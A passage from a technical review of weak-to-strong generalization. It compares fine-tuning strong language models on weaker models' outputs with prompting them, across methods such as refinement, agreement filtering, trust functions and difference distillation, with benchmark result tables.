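However, the mixture model's averaging makes less sense for text. In the problem about Bob's roommates, the weak answer was 15 and the correct answer was 25. A student that averages numbers could move from 15 to 20 and halve its error, but on a maths test 20 is as wrong as 15. A language model would instead write each competing solution some of the time.

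The mixture model also does not account for damage caused by unfamiliar wording. In the model, if all the weak answers are right, the supervisor's vector equals the target, so fine-tuning without a pull towards the original model should succeed completely. Yet training Llama 2 70B only on Gemma 2B solutions with correct final answers still left it below its prompted baseline. The mixture model cannot explain any part of that loss that comes from Gemma's wording.

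## Cases where training on weak outputs beats prompting

Some strong models score higher after training on a weaker model's outputs than when prompted. In the clearest case, a 14-billion-parameter model improved on four reasoning benchmarks after training on solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was worse at all four. Reinforcement learning had taught the smaller model to write out its reasoning, and the larger one had not had this training. But the experiment compared the trained model only with zero-shot prompting, so a better prompt might have achieved part of the gain.

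### Llama 3 70B on olympiad problems

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on the very hard problems in OlympicArena. They used only the English questions and left out programming tasks and questions that need an expert to mark them. That left 6,020 training questions without solutions and 313 test questions with answers.

The supervisor was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model. Unlike the supervisors in the school maths experiments, it was not first trained on correct solutions to this kind of problem. The student was the pretrained version of Llama 3 70B, which had no chat training.

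| Model and method | Score (%) | Correct out of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, zero-shot (weak floor) | 11.82 | 37 |
| Llama 3 70B, weak few-shot prompting | 8.63 | 27 |
| Llama 3 70B, plain weak fine-tuning | 12.46 | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on 746 filtered weak solutions | 12.78 | 40 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on its own solutions to the same 746 questions | 9.58 | 30 |

Plain weak fine-tuning beat prompting by twelve questions and the supervisor by two. The two-question margin is too small to be meaningful on a test of this size. The 3.8-point gain over prompting is about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores are independent. Because both models answered the same questions, the gain could still be significant, but only if at least 18 of the 27 questions that the prompted model solved were among the 39 that the trained model solved. PGR is unavailable because there were no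 correct solutions to train a ceiling model on.

The last two rows show the opposite of the GSM8K results, in which Llama 2 70B learned more from its own solutions than from Gemma's. Here, training on the small model's solutions led to ten more correct answers than training on the large model's own. That gap could also be chance, but it makes sense if the chat model set out its solutions better than the pretrained one did.

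The few-shot prompt may have been a bad one. If the supervisor was as accurate on the training questions as on the test, about 60% of random sets of four solutions would contain no correct solution. With a better prompt, the model would need to solve only twelve more questions (3.8 points) to remove the gain. Better prompts raised Llama 2 70B's GSM8K scores by more than that, though prompts may matter less on problems this hard.

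### Small models that have learned to reason

The results of Yuan and colleagues are much harder to attribute to chance. The supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning on MATH to write out their reasoning. The students were larger pretrained models from the same family. Each supervisor wrote one solution to each question from the three hardest levels of MATH, and the students trained on these solutions.

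The 7B student got worse on most benchmarks with the 0.5B supervisor, as reported above, but improved on all five with the 1.5B supervisor. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Supervisor | Student before training | All solutions | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.00 | 60.20 | 71.20 | 79.00 | 70.20 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.74 | 25.63 | 34.81 | 39.26 | 32.44 |
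| AMC 2023 | 27.50 | 40.00 | 52.50 | 62.50 | 42.50 |
| Minerva | 21.32 | 13.60 | 37.50 | 39.71 | 37.87 |
| GPQA | 25.76 | 14.14 | 31.82 | 33.33 | 35.86 |

Training on all the solutions, right and wrong, produced gains of about 3.7 standard errors each on MATH and OlympiadBench. Training on only the correct solutions helped more on every benchmark except GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but selecting them requires an answer key. Wrong solutions alone still produced most of the gain on MATH but added only one correct answer on the 40-question AMC test.

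More than half of the average gain comes from Minerva and GPQA, where the untrained student scored below its supervisor. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The untrained student scored 14%, which suggests that many of its answers were missing or unreadable. Training may have taught it little science and mainly helped it give answers that the scoring program could read.

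The 14B student is a cleaner test because it started above the 1.5B supervisor on every benchmark. After training on all the solutions, it rose from 62.2% to 70.2% on MATH, from 25.8% to 32.9% on OlympiadBench, from 28.3% to 32.7% on Minerva, and from 35.0% to 47.5% on AMC. The MATH and OlympiadBench gains are each nearly three standard errors. This is good evidence that training on unfiltered text from a worse model can improve a better one.

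Reinforcement learning had rewarded the supervisors for correct answers to MATH training questions, and the students' questions came from the same dataset. The supervisors had probably trained on many of these questions, so their solutions may have been more accurate than their test scores suggest. The standard design avoids this advantage by splitting the data.

### What the students picked up

After training, the 14B student's average answer on AMC grew from 644 tokens to 1,559, and the 7B student's from 883 to 1,546. Before training, the 7B student had answered the problem about chains of nested sets by writing a short program and making up its output instead of working through the cases. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because students trained by reinforcement learning scored higher on MATH even though their answers were shorter, averaging 1,003 and 1,122 tokens on AMC.

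To test whether the supervisor's training in reasoning mattered, Yuan and colleagues also trained the 7B student on outputs from the pretrained 32B model, which had no such training. This supervisor scored 60.4% on MATH, almost the same as the student's initial 60.2%, yet the student improved to 67.2%. Training on the 1.5B reasoner's outputs raised the student's score to 71.2%. So 7 of the 11 points gained with the reasoner did not depend on the supervisor having learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the other 4 could be chance.

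The contrast was larger on the other benchmarks. The student scored about 28% on Minerva with the 32B supervisor and 37.5% with the 1.5B reasoner. On AMC, it stayed at 40% with the 32B supervisor. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a supervisor's reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy. The Minerva result supports this, but the MATH result suggests that the student also learned something more basic, perhaps to finish its solutions in the expected form.

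Part of the gain may also come from greater consistency, which helps when a test allows only one randomly sampled answer per question. The untrained students might have closed some of the gap by choosing the most probable token at each step.

These students had room to improve. Reinforcement learning raised the 7B student to 80.2% on MATH, 20 points above its prompted score. Because this method trains a model on its own attempts, it probably relied heavily on abilities the student already had. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives 83.6% for the developer's instruction-tuned version of the model. That score is weaker evidence of hidden ability, because that tuning may have taught the model new methods.

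### Several cheap solutions for the price of one

Small models also have the advantage as supervisors of needing less computing power to run. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong model learns more from a small set of its own solutions or a larger set from a weaker model, when both sets take the same computing power to generate.

Generating a token takes about 2P arithmetic operations for a model with P parameters. If solutions are equally long, the same budget buys

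small model's solutions = (P_large / P_small) × large model's solutions

The ratio is three for the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. Bansal and colleagues compared three solutions per question from the small model with one from the large model, then thirty from the small model with ten from the large one. They kept only solutions with correct final answers.

Given three times as many attempts as the 27B model, the 9B model solved at least 11 percentage points more of the MATH training questions. It also wrote a greater variety of correct solutions, but flawed reasoning behind a correct answer was 7 percentage points more common in its solutions.

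The 27B student scored higher on MATH when trained on the small model's solutions than on its own, by 5.8% at the low budget and 4.3% at the high one. These relative gains are roughly 2 points each on a test of 500 problems, so either could easily be chance. GSM8K also showed small gains at both budgets, which makes the overall pattern more convincing than any single comparison. When both models wrote one solution per question, students trained on the small model's data did worse, so the advantage came from having more solutions.

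Neither comparison shows whether training beat prompting, because the results cover students trained on different data and leave out the 27B model's score before training. Bansal and colleagues had already written a four-example prompt to generate the 27B model's solutions, so measuring that score would have taken little extra work.

Two rough estimates of the missing score lead to different conclusions. Less than 35% of the prompted 27B model's sampled solutions to the training questions were correct. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), however, gives the pretrained model 42.1% on MATH. In the conference version of the study, Bansal and colleagues plot the 27B students' scores on an axis that runs from 39% to 49%. Every student therefore beat prompting by the first estimate, but some may have fallen short by the second. The second estimate is probably better because sampling with randomness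 tends to lower scores, though the test conditions may still have differed.

Bansal and colleagues also trained on all the solutions, without using an answer key to filter them. The 27B model's own solutions then worked slightly better than the 9B model's. This setup is the closest to plain weak fine-tuning, and weak data showed no advantage in it.

### When the student already reasons at length

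A weak supervisor's reasoning habits should help less if the student already has them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies such a student, R1-Distill-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question maths competition. The weaker model, a 1.5B reasoner improved by reinforcement learning, scored 51.3%.

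The student wrote its own solutions, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the weaker model's. This was enough to lower its score to about 50%, roughly the weaker model's level. Unlike in ordinary training on weak outputs, the student wrote all the text, so unfamiliar text cannot explain the drop.

Feng and colleagues then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the weaker model. For example, if that training had raised the model's probability for a token from 0.02 to 0.08, the student received a reward of log(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39, for using it. The student reached 63.1% with this method. The weaker model had learned something useful to a stronger one, but copying the whole model also passed on its limitations.

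### Conditions for a gain

These cases suggest three conditions that favour training over prompting: the prompt works badly, the supervisor has a habit or format that the student lacks, and the student has a lot of unused ability. The table compares cases with and without a gain. The second column gives the prompted baseline minus the weak floor, and "room" is the best score from another training method minus the prompted baseline. All numbers are in percentage points.

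| Student, test and supervisor | Baseline minus floor | New habit or format? | Room | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, OlympicArena, 8B chat model | −3.2 | Probably | Unknown | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Minerva, 1.5B reasoner | −7.7 | Yes | 24.6 | +23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH, 1.5B reasoner | +1.2 | Yes | 20.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH, 1.5B reasoner | +3.2 | Yes | 18.4 | +8.0 |
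| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH, 0.5B reasoner | +28.0 | Yes | 20.0 | −8.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024, 1.5B reasoner | +5.4 | Little | At least 6.4 | About −7 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K, Gemma 2B, zero-shot baseline | −6.8 | Yes | 53.6 | +10.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K, Gemma 2B, few-shot baseline | +31.3 | Little | 15.5 | −27.4 |

Unused ability in the student is not enough by itself for training on weak outputs to beat prompting. The 7B student had room to improve by 20 points on MATH with either supervisor, but its score rose with one and fell with the other. A new habit to learn from the supervisor was not enough either, since both supervisors had been trained to reason through reinforcement learning.

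The supervisors differed in how far they trailed the student. With the 1.5B supervisor, the 7B student had to recover only 6% of the gap between floor and ceiling to beat its prompted score on MATH, and it recovered 58%. With the 0.5B supervisor, it had to recover 58% and recovered 41%. A weak supervisor therefore seems more likely to help if it is only slightly worse than the prompted student. This is only a tendency, since on AMC the 7B student started 12.5 points ahead of the 1.5B supervisor and still gained five questions.

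The last two rows describe the same trained model, which outperforms zero-shot prompting but does much worse than few-shot prompting. This is the only case in the table where the published scores directly show that a better prompt would have outperformed training.

The same could be true of Llama 3 70B on OlympicArena, where the gain is small and the prompt did badly. It is also likely true of much of the gain on Minerva and GPQA, since clearer instructions about the answer might have fixed unreadable responses. The MATH gains are harder to dismiss because the students already had instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and adding examples can lower a model's MATH score, as it did for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

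The obvious test is to put a few of the 1.5B supervisor's long solutions in the 14B student's prompt. Four would fit easily, at around a thousand tokens each. If the student then reached 70% on MATH, fine-tuning would have added nothing beyond what prompting with those examples provides.

Letting the two models work together is another way to separate the effect of a reasoning habit from the effect of fine-tuning. *Allspark* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to take turns with a copy of itself in extending a line of reasoning. A stronger model then replaces the copy, continues the small model's reasoning and gives the final answer. The stronger model's weights never change, so any improvement comes from the text the small model contributes.

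## Ways to use weak outputs without falling below the baseline

Most methods that avoid falling below the prompted baseline either have the strong model write its own training text or use the weak supervisor only to choose what the strong model learns from. In the best GSM8K result, Llama 2 70B scored 7 to 11 points above its prompted baseline. Several other gains shrink or become hard to judge when compared with a better prompt. Some also depend little on the weak supervisor, because the strong model improves about as much when it learns from its own answers.

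### Refinement

In refinement, the weak supervisor's answers show the strong model what kind of answer to write, and the strong model supplies the content. Somerstep and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Put a few weak answers, with their questions, in the strong model's prompt. They used five for the pirate persona, three for GSM8K and two for MATH.
2. Add another training question and have the strong model answer it.
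3. Do the same for the remaining questions, ignoring the supervisor's answers to them.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on its new answers, leaving the examples out of the prompt.

The first two steps of refinement are weak few-shot prompting, so refinement teaches a model to do without a prompt what it already does with one. The student should therefore end up near its prompted baseline. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on all of its own few-shot GSM8K solutions, right and wrong, it scored between 0.1 and 2.1 points higher than with the prompt alone, depending on the supervisor.

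For the pirate task, Somerstep and colleagues compared refinement with versions of two remedies from the 2023 paper. In the first, *bootstrapping*, the weak supervisor trains GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. The second adds a confidence term, which the researchers could not do through OpenAI's service, so they instead gave each training question two answers, one from the supervisor and one from the strong model. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 10, with content first and style second.

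| Benchmark and supervisor | Refinement | Bootstrapping | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma 2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| TruthfulQA, Falcon 7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 2 7B | 8.08 / 6.71 | 6.14 / 8.65 | 8.58 / 2.42 |
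| AlpacaEval, Gemma 2B | 8.12 / 6.26 | 7.03 / 8.31 | 8.33 / 3.14 |
| AlpacaEval, Mistral 7B | 8.26 / 5.74 | 4.59 / 7.30 | 8.26 / 2.74 |
| AlpacaEval, Falcon 7B | 8.20 / 4.10 | 3.19 / 3.66 | 7.41 / 2.84 |

With Mistral as the supervisor on TruthfulQA, the refined and bootstrapped students reproduced the pirate style equally well, but the refined student scored 7.07 for content and the bootstrapped one 3.12. The student trained on both answers scored 7.18 for content but learned much less of the style, unsurprisingly, since half of its training text was in an ordinary voice. On AlpacaEval, refined students usually learned less of the style than bootstrapped ones.

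Refinement therefore kept the content score near the untrained model's and added only a style from the weak supervisor, which is very little information. In another version of the method, the strong model reads a batch of weak answers, sums up their style in one sentence, and then answers the training questions with that sentence as an instruction. In the analogies task, one summary was "friendly and engaging, using relatable examples and metaphors", which a person could have written without any weak outputs. This version improved the style scores, which suggests that a direct instruction would compete well with training.

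A strong model can also infer the wrong lesson when it summarizes weak outputs. In the biography experiment, the strong model inferred harmful values from text that misstated women's achievements, so Somerstep and colleagues had it correct each biography separately.

Refinement raised GPT-3.5-Turbo above its untrained score on both maths datasets. Two or three weak solutions were enough to show it the layout of the reference solutions, which may have helped with the strict grading, but too few to teach it much maths.

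### What refinement cannot fix

Somerstep and colleagues prove a guarantee for refinement in their mixture model of concepts. Up to a constant factor,

refined student's error ≤ dσ²/m + Σ (αₖ/α\*) exp(−nρ), with ρ = (w·β\*)² / 36σ²

Here m is the number of refined answers, n the number of weak examples in each prompt, d the length of the question vector, and σ² the noise. The sum runs over the wrong concepts. More refined answers shrink the first term, and more examples per prompt shrink the second. The supervisor's errors appear only in ρ.

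The guarantee is loose. In the earlier worked example, the overlap w·β\* was 0.6 and the noise variance was 1, so ρ is 0.01. Five weak examples then reduce the second term by only 5%, and reducing it to a twentieth of its original size takes about 300. Yet in that case, about 15 weak examples are enough on average to make the strong model 95% sure of the target.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* proves that some error remains when the number of examples per prompt is fixed. After reading the examples, the strong model still gives some probability to each wrong concept, unless the examples would be impossible under that concept. If it gives 5% probability to its ordinary voice, about 5% of the refined answers will be in that voice, however many there are, and the student will learn the same mixture. This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, where the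 error disappears only as the prompts get longer.

A persona experiment in the same paper is consistent with the proof. Training directly on the weak outputs lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely. A third method did well on both accuracy and persona transfer. It sampled answers from the strong model, grouped similar ones into clusters, and trained the model on the cluster closest to the weak outputs, so none of the training text came from the weak supervisor. This works only if the strong model already answers in the desired way some of the time, as the experimenters assumed here.

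### Keeping answers that two models agree on

Another way to choose training text in maths is to keep only the answers that two models agree on, because two models that reach the same answer to an open-ended question are probably both right. Yang and colleagues did this, and about nine in ten of the GSM8K answers they kept were correct.

They then added a stage that also used the supervisor's mistakes. The student solved each question ten times, and if at least six solutions gave the same answer, the method treated that answer as correct. It then paired a preferred solution with a rejected one. If the supervisor's solution had the accepted answer, it was preferred over a student solution with a different answer. Otherwise, it was rejected in favor of a student solution with the accepted answer. In the problem about Bob's roommates, the student was trained to favor its own answer of 25 over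 the supervisor's 15. DPO and ORPO, two methods for training on such pairs, raise the probability of the preferred solution relative to the rejected one.

The table gives GSM8K scores for Llama 2 70B in percent. The preference stage started from the model in the "both texts" column, which had gone through a second round of agreement filtering.

| Supervisor | Weak few-shot prompting | Agreed, supervisor's text | Agreed, own text | Agreed, both texts, second round | Then DPO | Then ORPO |
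|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.48 | 42.91 | 59.21 | 56.03 | 64.52 | 63.91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.06 | 53.68 | 61.71 | 62.62 | 66.19 | 68.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.56 | 65.96 | 65.43 | 68.39 | 70.96 | 72.18 |

Filtering alone did not prevent the loss. The student still scored 14 points below prompting when trained on Gemma's agreed solutions, and 5 points below when trained on Llama 2 7B's. When it was trained on its own solutions to the same questions, it scored 3 to 4 points above prompting for all three supervisors. After the preference stage, the gain over prompting was between 7.1 and 10.6 points, and always at least three and a half standard errors. With Mistral and ORPO, the student answered three more questions correctly than the ceiling model.

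These gains are relative to a prompt with four randomly chosen solutions. With Gemma, the better prompt scores 64.06%, only six fewer correct answers than the best trained model in that row. Starting the whole procedure from the better prompt might have produced a larger gain, but Yang and colleagues report only the first filtering step from that starting point.

The weak supervisor seemed to help in the preference stage. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, Yang and colleagues also tried building the preference pairs entirely from the student's own solutions. DPO on those pairs left the score at 62.40%, slightly below where it started. When the pairs included the supervisor's solutions, the score was 66.19%, a difference of about two standard errors. They argue that pairs built from the student's own text only train it to prefer the answers it already gives most often. A weak solution adds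 text from outside, though solutions by any other model might have worked as well.

Agreement between the models is less useful on hard problems because they agree less often. On MATH, Gemma and the strong model agreed on only 448 of 6,000 questions. Training on the strong model's solutions to those questions gave 11.4%, compared with 12.6% from prompting. Yang and colleagues then added unfiltered data and the preference stage. With ORPO, the students scored between 15% and 17%, or 3.4 to 5.2 points above prompting, but only the largest gain, with Mistral, exceeds two standard errors. DPO lowered the MATH scores instead, and one student ended a point below its prompted baseline.

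With the full method, Llama 3 70B answered 49 of 313 OlympicArena questions correctly, compared with 27 with the few-shot prompt and 37 for the supervisor. The few-shot prompt is the same one as before and may be poor, but the full method also beat the supervisor by a larger margin than plain weak fine-tuning did.

### Predicting when the weak supervisor is right

Agreement filtering needs a second answer to every question. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead uses the weak model's internal state to judge its answers. When the model finishes an answer, its last layer holds a list of numbers that reflects the question and everything the model has written. A small network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The paper trains this network on a benchmark with known answers, applies it to a different benchmark in the same format, and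 keeps the answers with the highest estimates.

They also trained students on the same number of randomly chosen weak answers, which gives a new comparison between plain weak fine-tuning and the untrained student. The table shows average percent accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. OLMo 2 1B supervised the OLMo students, and Qwen3 0.6B supervised the Qwen students.

| Student | Untrained | Plain weak fine-tuning | Trusted weak answers | Correct answers |
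|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B (its own supervisor) | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (its own supervisor) | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

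Plain weak fine-tuning improved every student, including a 14B model that started 27 points ahead of its supervisor. The two models that were fine-tuned on their own answers, mistakes included, gained 5.9 and 6.6 points, about as much as the larger students gained from a separate weak supervisor. Much of the improvement may therefore come from practice with the test format or from more consistent answers. These students also learned to pick an option rather than imitate a written solution, so they had little faulty reasoning or unfamiliar style to copy.

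Filtering helped OLMo 2 13B most, raising its gain from 0.9 points to 7.1. For the Qwen students, it added 1.0 to 2.4 points over plain weak fine-tuning. A simpler filter did almost as well for the Qwen students, with scores within 0.6 points of the trust function's. It kept the answers to which the weak model gave the highest probability after seeing five solved examples.

For maths, the students wrote their own solutions instead of imitating the weak model's text, and received a reward when their final answer matched the weak model's. The table shows their accuracy on AIME competition problems, in percent.

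| Student | Supervisor and its score | Untrained | Random weak answers | Trusted weak answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B, 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 1.7B, 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B, 10.9 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Itself, 18.9 | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

Again, every student ended well above its untrained score, and the 8B student did about as well with its own answers as with a weaker model's. Even with random weak answers, it scored within 1.6 points of what it achieved with correct ones, so it is unclear how much the rewards had to do with correctness. Shao and colleagues raised this concern about spurious rewards in 2025, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues respond to it in an appendix.

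In a third set of experiments, on chess puzzles, every untrained student scored 0%, so no method could score below the baseline. Qwen3 14B scored 44.1% after training on trusted weak moves and 43.6% after training on the correct moves for the same puzzles, but only 39.9% after training on correct moves for an ordinary selection of puzzles. This suggests that the benefit came mainly from which puzzles the filter chose. Choosing easier puzzles doesn't fully explain it, since a random selection of the same difficulty gave only 35.9%.

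The trust function has an advantage over plain weak fine-tuning because it uses a set of questions with correct answers. A fair prompted baseline could include some of these questions and answers as examples.

### Transferring the difference between two weak models

Feng and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, transfers only what reinforcement learning changed in a weaker model. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, extend the idea to other pairs of models. They take a better weak model and a worse one, and add the difference between them to the strong model's own scores for each possible next token:

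teacher's probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

In this formula, z is the list of scores from a frozen copy of the strong model, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the better and worse weak models, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The student then writes its own solutions, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards this artificial teacher's by minimising KL(student‖teacher). Training on the student's own text, known as on-policy training, tends to do less harm.

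For example, suppose a solution must continue with either "20", which is right, or "10". The strong model gives "20" a probability of 0.7, the better weak model 0.4 and the worse one 0.1. Imitating the better weak model would lower the student's probability of "20" from 0.7 to 0.4. But the odds of "20" are six times higher in the better weak model than in the worse one. With α = 1, the teacher multiplies the strong model's odds by six, which raises the probability of "20" from 0.7 to 0.93.

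The student was Qwen3-8B. In the first experiments, the better weak model was a 4B model trained with reinforcement learning to be an expert in maths or programming, and the worse one was the same model before that training. The table shows the results, in percent, that Yu and colleagues report for supervised fine-tuning with these experts as teachers, next to those of the untrained student. Separate students learned maths and programming in the "one expert" column, while a single student learned from both experts in the last column.

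| Benchmark | 4B expert | Untrained student | Fine-tuned, one expert | Fine-tuned, two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.0 | 26.1 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.9 | 21.1 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 34.8 | 11.6 | 30.7 | 29.6 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 40.4 | 9.0 | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 86.3 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| MBPP+ | 71.0 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.1 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 25.7 |

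No fine-tuned student fell below its untrained score. On six of the seven benchmarks, the student trained with one expert beat its untrained score but stayed below that expert. The experts were smaller than the student, but each outscored the untrained student on every benchmark, so these results provide little evidence about supervisors that perform worse than the student.

The next table compares the methods by average score on the four maths and three programming benchmarks.

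| Training of the 8B student | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Fine-tuning, one expert | 45.7 | 59.7 |
| Fine-tuning, two experts | 46.8 | 60.4 |
| Own samples, matching one expert | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Own samples, matching two experts | 46.5 | 59.5 |
| Difference method, one expert | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| Difference method, two experts | 52.1 | 61.1 |
| Difference method, ordinary 4B minus 0.6B | 23.0 | 58.8 |
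| Difference method, 4B with a correct hint minus 4B with a wrong one | 18.4 | 58.7 |

With an expert, the difference method took the student past its teacher's 48.8% on maths. The two bottom rows are more relevant here because every model that supplied guidance was weaker than the student. The ordinary 4B model averaged 14.9% on maths and the 0.6B model 1.7%, yet using the difference between them raised the student's score by 6.0 points. Nearly half of that gain came from one competition, HMMT in November 2025. The hint method gained only 1.4 points on maths, and it needs a reference solution, so its information comes partly from correct answers. Yu and colleagues do not report results for plain fine-tuning in either of these settings, where a loss was most likely.

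Matching the expert directly produced two scores below the untrained student's. On MBPP+, the student trained with two experts scored 69.5%, down from 70.0% before training. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, a student trained on maths scored 25.9%, down from 26.3%. The difference method improved on the untrained score in both cases. Yu and colleagues interpret the IFBench result as a sign that the student absorbed the expert's limitations, but a drop of 0.4 points is weak evidence for that.

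The baseline is doubtful because Yu and colleagues turned off Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. A user who wanted better maths results would probably turn it on before training anything, but the main tables don't include the score with it on.

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the weak model a smaller role. The student learns by reinforcement learning from a program that checks its answers. Each answer produces an update g to the student's token scores, and the method strengthens the part of the update that lies along the weak model's own change, whose direction is d:

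new update = g + λ(d·g)d

If the checker's update g is (3, 4), the weak model's change d is (1, 0) and λ is 1, the new update is (6, 4). It is also (6, 4) if d is (−1, 0), so d determines which part of g is enlarged, while the sign of that part determines whether the student moves with the weak model or against it. (Early in training, Park and colleagues enlarge moves against the weak model less.) If g is zero, the new update is zero too, so the weak model cannot pull the student towards its own level.

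In their experiments, 8B students matched 4B teachers with 33% to 67% fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement learning needed, so using the weak model mainly saves training time. But the method needs a reliable checker, which people lack when they cannot judge a model's work.

### Leaving the strong model unchanged

Both refinement and the difference method guide a frozen strong model, then train a student to reproduce the guided behaviour. The guided model can also be used without that training, which means weak few-shot prompting for refinement and having the artificial teacher write answers directly for the difference method. Liu and colleagues used such formulas in 2021 and 2024 to steer models as they generate text, and Yu and colleagues turned them into a training signal. Comparing the student's score with the artificial teacher's would show what the training added, but the main tables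 don't include the teacher's score.

Because the model's weights are frozen, it keeps what it learned in training, and setting α to zero restores its original behavior exactly. Guided answers can still be worse than unguided ones. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, performance on most benchmarks fell again once α became too large, and without correct answers to check against, choosing a good value is as hard as choosing a good prompt. Guidance also takes more computation, nearly 60% more per token when the 4B and 0.6B models run alongside the 8B one.

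The weak model can also correct or evaluate the strong model's finished answers. Somerstep and colleagues mention earlier methods that use a separate *aligner* model to do this for a larger model. A corrector can introduce its own mistakes. An evaluator that only chooses among the strong model's answers is safer, because choosing at random gives the same average score as sampling one answer. The result falls below that baseline only if the evaluator tends to prefer wrong answers, for instance because they resemble its own mistakes.

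Choosing well among a strong model's sampled answers can often improve accuracy substantially. After two rounds of agreement filtering with Gemma as the supervisor, Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B solved 56% of GSM8K problems with its most probable answer, but 85% at least once in ten sampled attempts. To achieve that gain, an evaluator would have to recognise the correct solution among the ten, which a model that solves only a quarter of the problems may not be able to do.
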